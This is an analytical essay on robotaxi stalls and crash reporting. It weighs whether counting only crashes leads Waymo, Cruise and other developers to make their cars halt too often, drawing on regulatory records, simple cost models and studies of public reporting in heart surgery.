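The best defense of stalls is that most injure nobody. SlashGear reports no injuries in the July 4 jam, Luckritz saw no effect on patients in Austin, and the most striking San Francisco fire reports don't describe an injury from a stopped car. If the caution that causes stalls also prevents serious crashes, some delay may be acceptable. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarizes a CNN investigation that partly supports this defense. Waymo's data show fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but CNN also found disruptions to emergency crews and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

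Human drivers also double-park, break down and fail to pull over, and no company files a stoppage report when they do. Two of San Francisco's fire reports describe blockages that robotaxis and human drivers caused together. On April 5, 2022, a fire engine on its way to a fire found a garbage truck stopped in its lane. The engine would normally have gone around, but a Cruise car with nobody inside had stopped beside the truck in the opposite lane. The engine was stuck until the garbage truck's driver ran back and moved the truck.

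On March 11, 2023, a fire truck returning from a call couldn't get through Geary Street because cars were double-parked on the left and two Cruise cars were standing in the bus lane on the right. The firefighter who wrote the report added that double-parking was itself becoming a more common problem. In a tally of robotaxi incidents, both blockages would be attributed to Cruise.

The robotaxi records kept by the CPUC, the DMV and the cities leave out human-driven cars, so we can't tell from them whether robotaxis block streets more often per mile than human drivers do. In November 2023, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress (2023) urged San Francisco and the CPUC to publish overdue data on crashes by human drivers because, it said, policymakers needed a local comparison. The same argument applies to blockages, but the group asked only for data on crashes and injuries.

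The SFCTA estimated that driverless cars drove 0.2% of the miles in San Francisco in the year to November 2022, so other vehicles drove about 500 times as far. The fire department filed nearly 60 reports about driverless cars in 16 months. By a rough calculation, human drivers would have had to interfere with fire crews about 30,000 times in the same period, or about 60 times a day, to match that rate per mile.

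Robotaxis drove more in 2023, which would lower that number, while incidents that firefighters didn't report would raise it. Sixty a day is not absurd for a crowded city if it includes every driver who is slow to pull over. But the length of each blockage also matters. Luttropp wrote that human drivers almost always move when firefighters tell them to, while robotaxis had repeatedly failed to. Robotaxis could therefore delay crews more than human drivers do, even if they block them no more often.

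### When moving was worse: the Cruise collision of October 2, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly paper. Cruise later lost its driverless permits.

This case is the strongest objection to the view that robotaxis should always clear the lane. If the car had stayed where it was, it might have blocked traffic for an hour, but that would have been far better than dragging a pedestrian along the road. The case also shows the limits of the argument about energy, because the car's complete stop protected the pedestrian only until the car moved again.

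The collision supports a rule that after a collision, or whenever a person might be under or against the car, a robotaxi should not move until somebody has confirmed that it is safe. A human driver would get out and look. A robotaxi has to rely on its sensors, a remote employee or people at the scene, so confirmation may take longer. The collision doesn't show that a robotaxi should stay put in every uncertain situation. When one has stopped at a row of cones or in front of a fire engine, nothing suggests that it has just hit someone. A single collision also can't show how often moving a stopped car would injure anyone.

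Pulling over, even slowly and for a short distance, can also be disastrous if the software is wrong about what is next to the wheels. If the DMV's 2026 rules had been in force, staying put until staff retrieved the car would have added an immobilization to Cruise's record. The collision would have been a reportable crash either way, so counting events would have made the safer choice look slightly worse.

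In less severe cases, robotaxis have also kept driving when they should have stopped. Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a Waymo car was obeying a police officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer.

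During the March 2023 windstorm, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape on Clay Street in San Francisco and caught a fallen trolley wire on their roofs. They dragged it half a block before stopping. Transit staff had already switched off power to the wire. If the cars had stopped at the tape and waited for help, they would have delayed hardly anyone, because firefighters had already closed the street.

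## Does counting only crashes encourage halting? The argument step by step

A developer that has to report crashes but not stalls may have a reason to make its cars stop whenever they are unsure. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion, which is itself open to question:

1. Developers can trade fewer crashes for more stalls.
2. Reporting a crash adds to what the crash costs the developer.
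3. An unreported stall costs the developer less than it costs other people.
4. Developers respond to these costs when they set how sure a car must be before it proceeds.
5. The result is more halting than the public would choose.

The argument best fits California before January 2025, when neither state agency counted stalls. It still fits the federal order, which covers only crashes. It fits California less well in December 2026, because both state agencies now count some stalls.

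### The halting threshold

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a row of cones and can either drive through the gap or stop in the lane. Four quantities matter to the developer:

- p, the chance of a crash if the car proceeds
- q, the chance of a crash if it stops
- C, what a crash costs the developer
- S, what a stall costs the developer

Stopping reduces the expected cost of a crash from pC to qC, but it costs S. A developer that wants to keep its own costs down would therefore have the car halt when

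(p − q)C > S

If stopping carries no risk of a crash, q is zero and the threshold is S divided by C. The table shows how the threshold changes, using invented dollar values.

| Cost of a crash (C) | Cost of a stall (S) | The car halts if the crash risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $500,000 | $500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $550,000 | $50 | 0.91 in 10,000 |
| $550,000 | $55 | 1 in 10,000 |
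| $500,000 | $100 | 2 in 10,000 |

The third row adds a $50,000 reporting cost to each crash. This is only a tenth of C, so the threshold falls only slightly, from 1 in 10,000 to about 0.91 in 10,000. The car behaves differently only when the risk lies between those two values.

Reporting therefore matters only if its cost makes up a large part of C or S. Stalls are cheap in this example, so even a small reporting cost per stall has a large effect. An extra $5 per stall cancels the effect of the $50,000, and an extra $50 doubles the original threshold.

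In practice q isn't zero, because other drivers run into stopped cars. If q were 0.5 in 10,000, the threshold in the first row would rise to 1.5 in 10,000. So counting crashes can discourage halting in places where a stopped car is likely to be hit. This effect has probably weakened since June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes in which a stationary car was hit. The formula uses the same C for both kinds of crash, although being hit from behind usually costs a developer less than hitting a pedestrian.

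### Trading crashes for stalls

The software can only estimate the risk at the cones, and a cautious setting halts the car in many safe situations. Suppose a fleet meets a million uncertain situations, and in 100 of them the car would crash if it drove on. The table compares two settings of the software with a better version. These numbers are invented too.

| | Crashes | Unnecessary stalls |
|---|---|---|
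| Old software, bold setting | 10 | 10,000 |
| Old software, cautious setting | 5 | 30,000 |
| Better software | 5 | 5,000 |

With the old software, the cautious setting prevents five crashes but causes 20,000 more stalls, or 4,000 for each crash prevented. If a stall costs the developer $50, those 4,000 stalls cost $200,000, which is less than the $500,000 a crash costs, so the developer chooses the cautious setting. At $500 per stall, the 4,000 stalls cost $2 million, and the developer keeps the bold setting.

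Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how keeping out of the way can conflict with staying stopped. The company describes the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers the software in 3,067 cars. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as public and school buses. In the fall of 2025, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but drove on too soon because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Its fix stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

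The feature had existed for some time, and the fault appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. So this wasn't simply a matter of choosing a bolder setting. With better predictions, a car could wait for children to cross and still clear the way for a city bus.

The first premise can fail when the software improves. In the table, the better software has half as many crashes and half as many stalls as the old software's bold setting. A developer that makes its cars better at recognizing an open lane can reduce one error without increasing the other. Waymo made this kind of change after the December 2025 power cut, when it gave its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

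With better software, the developer still has a choice. It could use the improvement to reduce stalls, or set the new software so cautiously that crashes fall to two and stalls return to 20,000. If only crashes count against the developer, it may prefer the second option. So the premise holds for any one version of the software, but stalls and crashes can both fall over several years.

Stalls and crashes may also share causes. When the CPUC adopted its 2024 reporting rules, it expected details of incidents without a collision to provide "leading indicators" of problems before something more serious happened. That makes sense if the same weakness, such as poor recognition of a road crew's signals, makes cars stall in some places and drive into danger in others, in which case fixing it would reduce both problems.

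### What a crash report adds

Reporting a serious crash costs almost nothing compared with the crash itself. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours. If an hour of staff time costs $150, the paperwork adds $300 to a crash that already costs $500,000, which changes the threshold by less than 0.1%.

The report's consequences could do the company much more harm. A crash report can start an investigation or lead a regulator to review a permit more closely. It also adds to the public record that journalists and researchers use to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Waymo uses this comparison in its advertising. In late 2025 it claimed 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and a company that makes such a claim has a reason to avoid any crash that would worsen the figure.

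An obvious objection is that serious crashes become known even without a reporting rule. If a robotaxi badly injures a pedestrian, the police, the victim's lawyers and the local news will hear about it. The developer would face most of the consequences anyway, so the rule adds little.

The objection is much weaker for minor crashes. Suppose a car could squeeze past a double-parked van but might scrape it. A scrape costs the developer $2,000, and reporting it adds $1,000. With S at $50, the threshold drops from 1 in 40 to 1 in 60, a far larger change than in the serious crash above. If reporting does make robotaxis more hesitant, the effect is most likely in tight spaces at low speed, where a crash would probably be cheap and a car can easily block the street. The federal damage threshold doesn't exempt such scrapes.

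### Who pays for an ordinary stall

When a car stalls, the developer pays for staff time and perhaps a tow, and loses the fares the car could have earned. If the car holds up a bus carrying 50 people, the developer pays nothing for their delay unless they complain or the city finds a way to make the company pay. The delay that the developer doesn't pay for is probably large on a narrow street and close to zero on a wide one.

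However, delays can lose a company fares even if it doesn't have to report them. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, interviewed a San Francisco resident who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo cars but avoided taking them downtown after one left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture.

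Stalls can also become news without a report. During the December 2025 power cut, people posted videos of the stopped Waymo cars on social media (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

But it took a widespread outage to attract that much attention, so S is probably small for an isolated stall and much larger when many cars stop together. If a developer sets its threshold with isolated stalls in mind, its cars could halt far too often during a widespread outage.

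S also depends on how quickly the company helps a stuck car. If stalls have little consequence for the company, it has less reason to hire enough remote agents, so each stall may last longer even if the number of stalls stays the same. The argument about thresholds doesn't account for this. A company could halve the obstruction by answering its cars sooner, without changing how cautious they are.

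### Whether developers respond

Engineers probably don't program the threshold from estimates of C and S. They also have to follow traffic law and internal safety rules, and work within the limits of what the sensors can detect. In the school bus case, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved the software change, and its Safety Board later decided on the recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

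The premise doesn't require anyone to do an explicit calculation, because any setting implies an exchange rate between the two errors. A committee that accepts 4,000 extra stalls to prevent one crash is acting as if a crash were at least 4,000 times as bad as a stall. If managers later hear many complaints about stuck cars, they may ask for a different setting, which has the same effect as raising S.

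Waymo's behavior in 2025 suggests that developers respond to incentives, but not in the direction the argument predicts. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars became disruptive. The cars learned, for example, to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. In an interview broadcast by KRWG (2025), Bindley said Waymo denied deliberately making its cars bend the rules.

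Federal crash reporting had been in force for four years by then, and the company still made its cars less hesitant. As its fleet grew, the pressure to reduce stalls may have increased enough to outweigh whatever pressure reporting added to avoid crashes. That supports the claim that developers respond to such pressure, but weakens the claim that unreported stalls put little pressure on them.

Another possible explanation is that Waymo wanted its stoppage count to look better. The CPUC began collecting stoppage data in January 2025, the same year people noticed the change. Ludwick didn't give this as a reason. The company also keeps its routine figures confidential, so they must create little public pressure, though the CPUC can see them.

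A fair test would compare how often the same company's cars stalled before and after January 2025, in California and in a state that didn't start counting stalls. If stalls fell only in California, reporting would be a plausible cause. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the companies didn't have to count stalls before 2025 and Waymo's quarterly figures since then are confidential.

Companies may also halt their cars for reasons unrelated to reporting, such as fear of lawsuits or the limits of the technology. These reasons could lead to the same stalls under any reporting rule.

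### How much halting the public would choose

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the public also bears part of the harm from crashes. It follows only if the developer bears a smaller share of the harm from stalls than of the harm from crashes.

In the earlier example, a 12-minute stall delays bus riders by a combined 24 hours. If an hour of their time is worth $20, the riders lose $480, and adding the developer's own $50 brings the total cost of the stall to about $530. If the full cost of a crash is $500,000 and the developer pays all of it, the public would want the car to halt only when the crash risk is above about 1 in 950. The developer's threshold is still 1 in 10,000. At a risk of 1 in 2,000, the car halts even though the public would be better off if it drove on.

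Suppose instead that the crash does $5.3 million of harm in total, of which the developer still pays only $500,000. The public's threshold becomes 1 in 10,000, the same as the developer's. The developer ignores most of the harm from both stalls and crashes, and the two errors cancel out. If the crash did even more harm, the developer's cars would halt too rarely.

The stall may also cost much less than in this example. If the buses can get around the robotaxi and riders lose only three hours in total, the stall costs about $110 altogether. With the $500,000 crash, the public's threshold is then 2.2 in 10,000, not far above the developer's. The amount of excessive halting depends on the street and the time of day as much as on the reporting rules. It also depends on how often cars meet a risk between the two thresholds, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of that.

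The public might consider more than money when weighing crashes against delays. People may reasonably accept many hours of delay to prevent one death, and they may object more to a crash that a company could have prevented than to the same harm from an ordinary accident. Either view would lower the threshold the public wants and make today's halting easier to defend.

### The multitask model

Economists have a general account of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the test doesn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also cites a teacher in South Carolina who passed test answers to her students to improve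 her own performance rating.

In the model, a principal (the employer) pays an agent (the worker), who decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. In the two-task version, the principal can measure only the first task, and only imperfectly. The agent earns a fixed wage plus an amount α for each unit of measured performance. The agent works on the first task until α no longer makes up for the effort of producing another unit. The second task earns no extra pay, so the agent does only as much of it as they are willing to do without any.

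The principal then has to choose α. If the agent doesn't mind risk and does some work on both tasks, the best choice is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (K₁₂ / K₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. K₁₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes when the agent does more of the measured one. K₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it.

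Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If the tasks compete and K₁₂/K₂₂ is 0.5, the best reward is 6. If the tasks are independent, the best reward is 10. If they help each other and the ratio is −0.5, it rises to 14, because rewarding the measured task also brings more of the other one.

In an extreme case, the agent doesn't care how they divide their effort, and the job is worthless if they neglect the unmeasured task. The best contract is then a fixed wage with no reward for the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home contractor. The owner can easily measure whether the work finishes on time, but a bonus for speed could lead the contractor to put less effort into details that are harder to measure.

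For robotaxis, the measured task is avoiding crashes, while avoiding stalls went unmeasured until 2025. Whether the model supports the argument depends on how well its assumptions fit robotaxis.

Preventing collisions and getting cars out of dead ends compete for engineers' time. But better recognition of cones and hand signals helps with both, so K₁₂ could be positive or negative. The two signs lead to opposite answers in the model.

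Stalls could always be measured, even when they went unreported, because the companies have logs, and the CPUC now collects data from them. If nobody could measure stalls, the model might imply weaker penalties for crashes, which few people would want. Since regulators can measure stalls, they can start counting them and leave the crash rules unchanged.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model assumes one principal who sets the pay, but a robotaxi company answers to NHTSA, two California agencies and its own passengers, who can leave if they get stuck too often. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider agents who own the asset they work with, such as franchisees. Strong rewards for output are safer for these agents because they lose money if they neglect the asset. A robotaxi company similarly owns its reputation with passengers, but not the time of people stuck behind its cars. The model therefore fits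 delays to other road users better than delays to passengers.

The model suits steady rewards such as piece rates or commissions, where pay rises gradually with performance over a month or a year. It fits poorly when a company can lose its permit after one terrible crash.

Risk aversion, at least, isn't a problem. The distortion can arise even if the agent is indifferent to risk.

The model is also about effort, whereas a developer can make its cars halt more often just by changing a setting. The model helps explain why a company might assign too few engineers or remote agents to stalls, but the halting rule better explains why it would change the setting. The two effects could even work against each other if the engineers hired to prevent crashes also made the cars less likely to stall.

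### Heart surgeons and the patients they refused

Medicine is a closer test than schools because medical regulators have published one kind of error and left out its opposite. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992 with figures for both hospitals and surgeons. A very sick patient's death counted if the surgeon had operated, but not if the surgeon had refused and the patient died without the operation. Refusing to operate is like a robotaxi halting instead of driving through the gap in the cones.

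In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as the patients who had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but have little influence over who has a heart attack.

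After the reports began, surgery shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones, and hospitals became better matched to their patients. Overall, spending rose and health worsened, especially among the sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the reports did more harm than good in the short run. According to a University of Bristol summary, severely ill patients received less effective treatments that the reports didn't cover.

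Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements in care, but many looked only at patients who had surgery. The death rate in that group can fall without any improvement in care if surgeons refuse the sickest people. Likewise, a robotaxi company's crash rate can fall because its cars stall more often, and that rate leaves out the harm the stalls cause.

In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had made them accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on decisions.

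Later evidence is mixed. In *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (2019), Kelham, Wragg and Jones note that reviews find mostly positive effects on patients, possibly including fewer deaths, but individual studies differ widely. (PCI is a procedure to open a blocked heart artery without bypass surgery.) In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026), Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues describe both modest improvements in some outcomes and avoidance of high-risk cases.

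Two comparisons between American states show how uncertain the size of the effect is:

- After Massachusetts introduced public reporting, 41.1% of patients in one study had PCI, against 45.6% in states without reporting. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* gives an odds ratio of 0.81 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 1.38, which allows for no difference at all. It also gives a P value of 0.03, perhaps for a different comparison.
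- Patients whose hearts suddenly couldn't pump enough blood received mechanical support less often in states with reporting, and more of them died in the hospital, according to *Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support*. Among those who had also had a heart attack, the difference in deaths was not significant.

Evidence from hospitals also hints that publishing figures on delay may reduce it. In the Italian region of Lazio, the share of patients who had PCI within 48 hours rose from 22.5% to 29.4% after the region reported its hospitals' results, compared with a rise from 22.5% to 27.1% in regions without such a program, according to *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*. Prompt surgery for hip fractures also increased in Lazio but not in the other regions. If the published results included these waiting times, publishing them may have led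 hospitals to treat patients faster.

The comparison with robotaxis has limits. Bypass operations became more common overall in New York and Pennsylvania, even as the sickest patients had fewer of them. This suggests that people avoid hard cases, which a robotaxi company could do by staying off difficult streets as well as by halting on them. Surgeons also judge each patient themselves, often knowing more about the risk than the published data show, while a robotaxi company uses the same software across its whole fleet. Regulators who obtained the company's logs could check its choices far more easily than a surgeon's reasons for turning a patient away.

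## Other reasons to halt: money, liability and engineering

A robotaxi company would have reasons to make its cars halt even if nobody collected crash reports. A serious crash can bring lawsuits, the loss of a permit or the end of the company, and a car that can no longer drive reliably has to stop. But companies also have commercial reasons to avoid stalls, even stalls that no regulator counts. If these pressures are strong enough, the reporting rules may make little difference to how often the cars halt.

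### What a stall costs the company

The most detailed public figures come from a hearing on August 7, 2023, three days before a scheduled vote on Cruise's expansion. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Cruise had 177 retrievals that year over almost 2.1 million driverless miles, which the company put at one every 11,500 miles. Only 26 involved a passenger. The other 85% had no passenger on board who could complain or switch to another service, though someone may have been waiting for a ride.

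Nobody gave a cost per retrieval, but if each one cost $500 in staff time, towing and lost fares, the 177 retrievals would have cost $88,500, or about four cents for every mile the fleet drove. Most of the actual expense is probably in keeping people ready. Lety Cavalcante, who ran Waymo's operations center, told the hearing that the company stationed roadside teams across its service area and took about ten minutes on average to retrieve a car. Waymo pays those teams however many cars they retrieve, so preventing stalls saves very little unless the company can then manage with fewer teams.

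Remote assistance may be cheap too. According to TechYes, Kyle Vogt, who ran Cruise, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average, which he thought was low enough that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". At 3%, one fully occupied agent could cover 33 cars. If the agent cost $30 an hour (an invented figure), that would be about 90 cents per car per hour, and halving the need for help would save 45 cents.

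Vogt was writing about all remote assistance, including help given while a car keeps moving. He also thought it useful to have people review certain situations. Still, his comment suggests that cost alone gave Cruise little reason to make its cars need less help. The cost could rise if regulators set standards for remote assistance staff. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance because companies' policies and staff qualifications vary widely.

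Stalls would cost a company much more if they limited its growth. In mid-2023, the SFMTA's director, Jeffrey Tumlin, proposed such a limit. A company whose cars often stopped in the road would have to stay out of busy areas and off the streets at peak hours, much like a driver with a learner's permit, according to Local News Matters. Cruise and Waymo pointed to the safety data they had published, including Cruise's claim of 54% fewer collisions than human drivers. The CPUC approved both companies' expansions that August without any such condition. So a good crash record helped a company expand despite a poor record on stalls.

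### What a crash can cost

Cruise's experience later that month complicates this, because the company agreed to the DMV's request to cut its fleet by 50%. Taking half the cars off the road costs far more than fetching a few. The California State Assembly paper attributes the cut to both crashes and blocking incidents, so the stalls clearly contributed even though Cruise didn't have to report them, but it isn't possible to say how much.

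The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after the dragging collision of October 2, 2023. Cruise paused its operations on October 26 and did not resume even supervised driving until May 2024. The robotaxi business never returned, and General Motors eventually stopped funding it.

A small chance of such an outcome can outweigh everything else in the halting calculation. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and one serious crash in 1,000 would end it. This adds $10 million to the expected cost of a serious crash, 200 times the $50,000 reporting cost in the earlier example. If a stall costs $50 and the crash itself costs $500,000, the car would halt when the risk of a serious crash exceeded 1 in 210,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. Including the reporting cost as well would change the threshold by less than half a percent.

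But Cruise is an awkward example of why cars should halt, because its car had already stopped and did the additional harm when it moved again. The State Assembly paper says the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. A manager at another company could conclude that a car should stay put after a collision, or that the company should show regulators the whole video, but neither lesson helps much in deciding what a car should do at a row of cones.

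The DMV's only earlier action of this kind also followed a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV revoked the company's permit soon after learning of the crash from a report. This case supports the argument about reporting, because nobody else was involved and the DMV might not have heard about the crash otherwise. The risk of losing a permit therefore comes partly from the duty to report crashes. Since then, the DMV has restricted Waymo's freeway driving over incidents without a collision, so avoiding crashes is no longer enough to protect a company from sanctions.

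Lawsuits also make crashes more expensive than stalls. The California DMV requires companies with a deployment permit to show that they can pay judgments for injury, death or property damage from "collisions or accidents". The requirement doesn't mention delay. The cars must also carry a recorder that stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, which could become evidence in court.

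An injured pedestrian may have large medical bills and a long absence from work. A bus rider who loses 12 minutes behind a stalled car has lost $4 if their time is worth $20 an hour, and is unlikely to hire a lawyer. But if a stall delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the family could seek a great deal of money. They would have to show that the delay contributed to the death, which remained in dispute after the August 2023 ambulance incident.

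People injured in crashes could bring claims even without a federal reporting order, although public crash reports can help a lawyer find similar cases. Liability therefore gives companies a strong reason to be cautious about serious crashes, whether or not they have to report them.

### Why engineers make cars stop

The Pony.ai crash also shows why a car needs a safe way to stop that still works after its main system fails. According to the State Assembly paper, small rounding errors could make the software register the car as being in the wrong place. The system shut itself off, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds.

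California's 2026 rules require companies to explain how their systems reach a minimal risk condition, and how a driverless car would come to a controlled stop if its system couldn't reach one. These requirements give engineers a good reason to design a reliable stop, but they apply to failures and don't require a working car to halt whenever it is unsure about a gap in the cones.

Cruise's account of its 177 retrievals gives some idea of how many stops such requirements might explain. Prashanthi Rao Raman, its head of government affairs, divided them into four categories at the 2023 hearing:

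| Cause given by Cruise | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Product issues, including tablets, windows and doors | 54% | 96 |
| Interference by the public, such as slashed tires | 22% | 39 |
| Remote staff ordering a stop too early | 17% | 30 |
| Lost connection to Cruise's systems | 7% | 12 |

Raman said a car that lost its connection was designed to reach a minimal risk condition, as the DMV's rules required. Lost connections account for only about 12 of the retrievals. Some of the product issues may also have forced the car to stop, since a robotaxi shouldn't drive with a door open. However, that category is too broad to separate broken parts from weaknesses in the driving software.

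The third category is the best direct evidence of needless halting. In about 30 cases, a remote employee told the car to stop prematurely, which Raman attributed to excessive caution. Cruise responded with better training and decision trees. Raman didn't mention crash reports as a reason for the caution. The decision to halt in these cases also depended partly on a person's judgment, which a company can influence without changing the software.

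The categories cover only stalls that needed someone to attend in person. Cruise left out stalls that ended with remote advice, and uncertainty about the road probably caused a larger share of those.

Engineering choices can also make stalls longer, for reasons unrelated to what companies have to report. At the hearing, David Margines, a product director at Waymo, said the company had rejected remote driving because of concerns about communication reliability and human factors. A Waymo car that can't use an agent's advice may therefore have to wait for a person to arrive, while a Tesla operator might be able to drive it away. Waymo's concern is reasonable, given that Tesla's remote operators have driven cars into an SUV and a fence.

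### NHTSA's investigation of Cruise

The federal investigation of Cruise covered stalls from the beginning. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the document that opened the investigation, describes two problems, braking too hard and becoming immobilized, in an estimated 242 cars. It is dated December 12, 2022, although the State Assembly paper puts the opening in 2023.

Companies had reported three braking incidents to NHTSA under the Standing General Order because another road user had hit the Cruise car from behind. The agency had heard about the immobilizations from Cruise, the media and San Francisco's transportation agencies, and didn't know how many there had been. It planned to examine how often they happened, how long they lasted and what harm they did. The dangers it listed included passengers getting out into traffic, drivers swerving into oncoming lanes and delays to emergency vehicles.

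So unreported stalls could draw federal action, at least when a city had documented them. In its information request to Cruise, NHTSA warned that ignoring the investigation could bring penalties of up to $24,423 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $122 million for a related series of violations.

That request was mostly about braking, though. It asked Cruise to list every incident in which a car had braked at more than 0.4 g at least partly because of a road user who wasn't ahead of it, and to provide videos, timelines and the causes of the incidents from 2022. Its only question about stalls was how the system was designed to handle fallback and minimal risk conditions.

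NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation on August 20, 2024, discusses immobilizations, so the agency did obtain some data on them. NHTSA had collected information from Cruise and five other operators. It counted 7,632 hard-braking events, whether or not the braking was appropriate, and found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user.

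According to the closing document, none of the immobilizations the agency reviewed led to a crash or an injury, and the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and how visible it was with its hazard lights on. The document doesn't give the number of immobilizations reviewed or how long they lasted.

The investigation ended with a recall that didn't address stalls. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers unexpected braking caused by the software in all 1,194 cars. NHTSA had asked for the recall in July 2024. Cruise disagreed with the agency's conclusion but filed the report to settle the matter. It had already installed the software updates that served as the remedy.

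The braking problem reached NHTSA through crash reports and ended in a recall, while the stalls reached it through complaints and led to no remedy. This could support the reporting argument, but the outcome could be explained just as well by the fact that the braking had injured people and the stalls apparently had not. The case also counts against the claim that counting crashes encourages halting, because braking hard for no good reason is a kind of halting, and the crash reports put pressure on Cruise to do less of it.

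Stalls also threatened Cruise's plans for the Origin, a new vehicle with no steering wheel. General Motors had asked NHTSA for an exemption from some federal standards so that Cruise could use it. In its comments on that request, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) raised Cruise's stalls and retrievals, and added that some newer incidents involved bad driving decisions instead. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) shows that Cruise had given NHTSA figures on retrievals, but that the public copy was redacted. A company asking a regulator for an exemption could therefore have to account for its stalls even without a general reporting rule.

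### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo has given a commercial reason and a safety reason for making its cars more assertive since 2025. Chris Ludwick told Bindley that the company needed assertive cars to expand in busy San Francisco. In SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), Margines said that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what other drivers expect. He also said Waymo's data showed that the cars had become safer, although SFist had not seen the data.

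If Margines is right, the tradeoff between crashes and stalls is less strict than the halting formula implies. A car that edges forward at a junction as a human driver would may be less likely to get stuck or to surprise the driver behind. Waymo doesn't seem to have published a comparison that shows whether the cars became safer because they were more assertive or because the same updates also improved how they recognized other road users.

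More assertive driving also causes problems. KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) describes abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. In December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) as part of an investigation into how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses. Waymo knew of no collisions in those incidents, so a car that drives on when it should wait can also draw federal action without a crash.

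In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA complained about cars that blocked ambulances and cars that drove into emergency scenes. The agency gave companies until the end of that month to explain how they would fix the problem, according to Axios. A company can't satisfy the agency by making its cars halt more often or less often everywhere, so the cars have to recognize an emergency scene and respond correctly, which is mainly an engineering problem.

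### Where the explanations predict different things

All of these explanations predict that robotaxis will sometimes halt too readily, but they differ on when that should change and where it should be worst.

| Comparison | If crash-only reporting is a major cause | If money, liability or engineering matter more | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California before and after January 2025 | Stalls fall when the CPUC starts counting them | Stalls follow software updates and business needs, with no change at that date | Retrieval rates fell in 2023, but nobody has published a comparable series across the date |
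| California and states without stall reporting | Fewer or shorter stalls in California | Similar stalls on similar streets | No comparable counts |
| Growing fleets | No fall in stalls per mile from growth alone | Stalls per mile fall as disruption begins to limit expansion | Cruise's retrieval rate fell in 2023 while complaints rose |
| Minor and serious crash risks | Unusual hesitation where a car might scrape something | Most hesitation where a car might injure someone | No published data on how cars weigh these risks |

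Companies could evidently reduce retrievals without a reporting rule. In 2023, before either state agency collected stall reports, Cruise said its retrieval rate had fallen to one every 30,000 miles in June, compared with one every 11,500 miles for January to mid-July as a whole. Waymo reported 58 events during passenger trips in the first half of the year and said its rate per mile in June was 80% lower than earlier in the year.

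I would not put much weight on the exact size of the improvement.

If Cruise drove an average distance in June, it had only about 11 retrievals in that single month, and five more would have made the rate one every 20,000 miles. Margines warned that Waymo had not had time to validate its data fully. Both companies chose their own definitions and presented the results just before an important vote.

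The companies may also have reacted early, because the CPUC had proposed stall reporting in May 2023. If they began improving then, a comparison of the months just before and after January 2025 would miss much of the effect.

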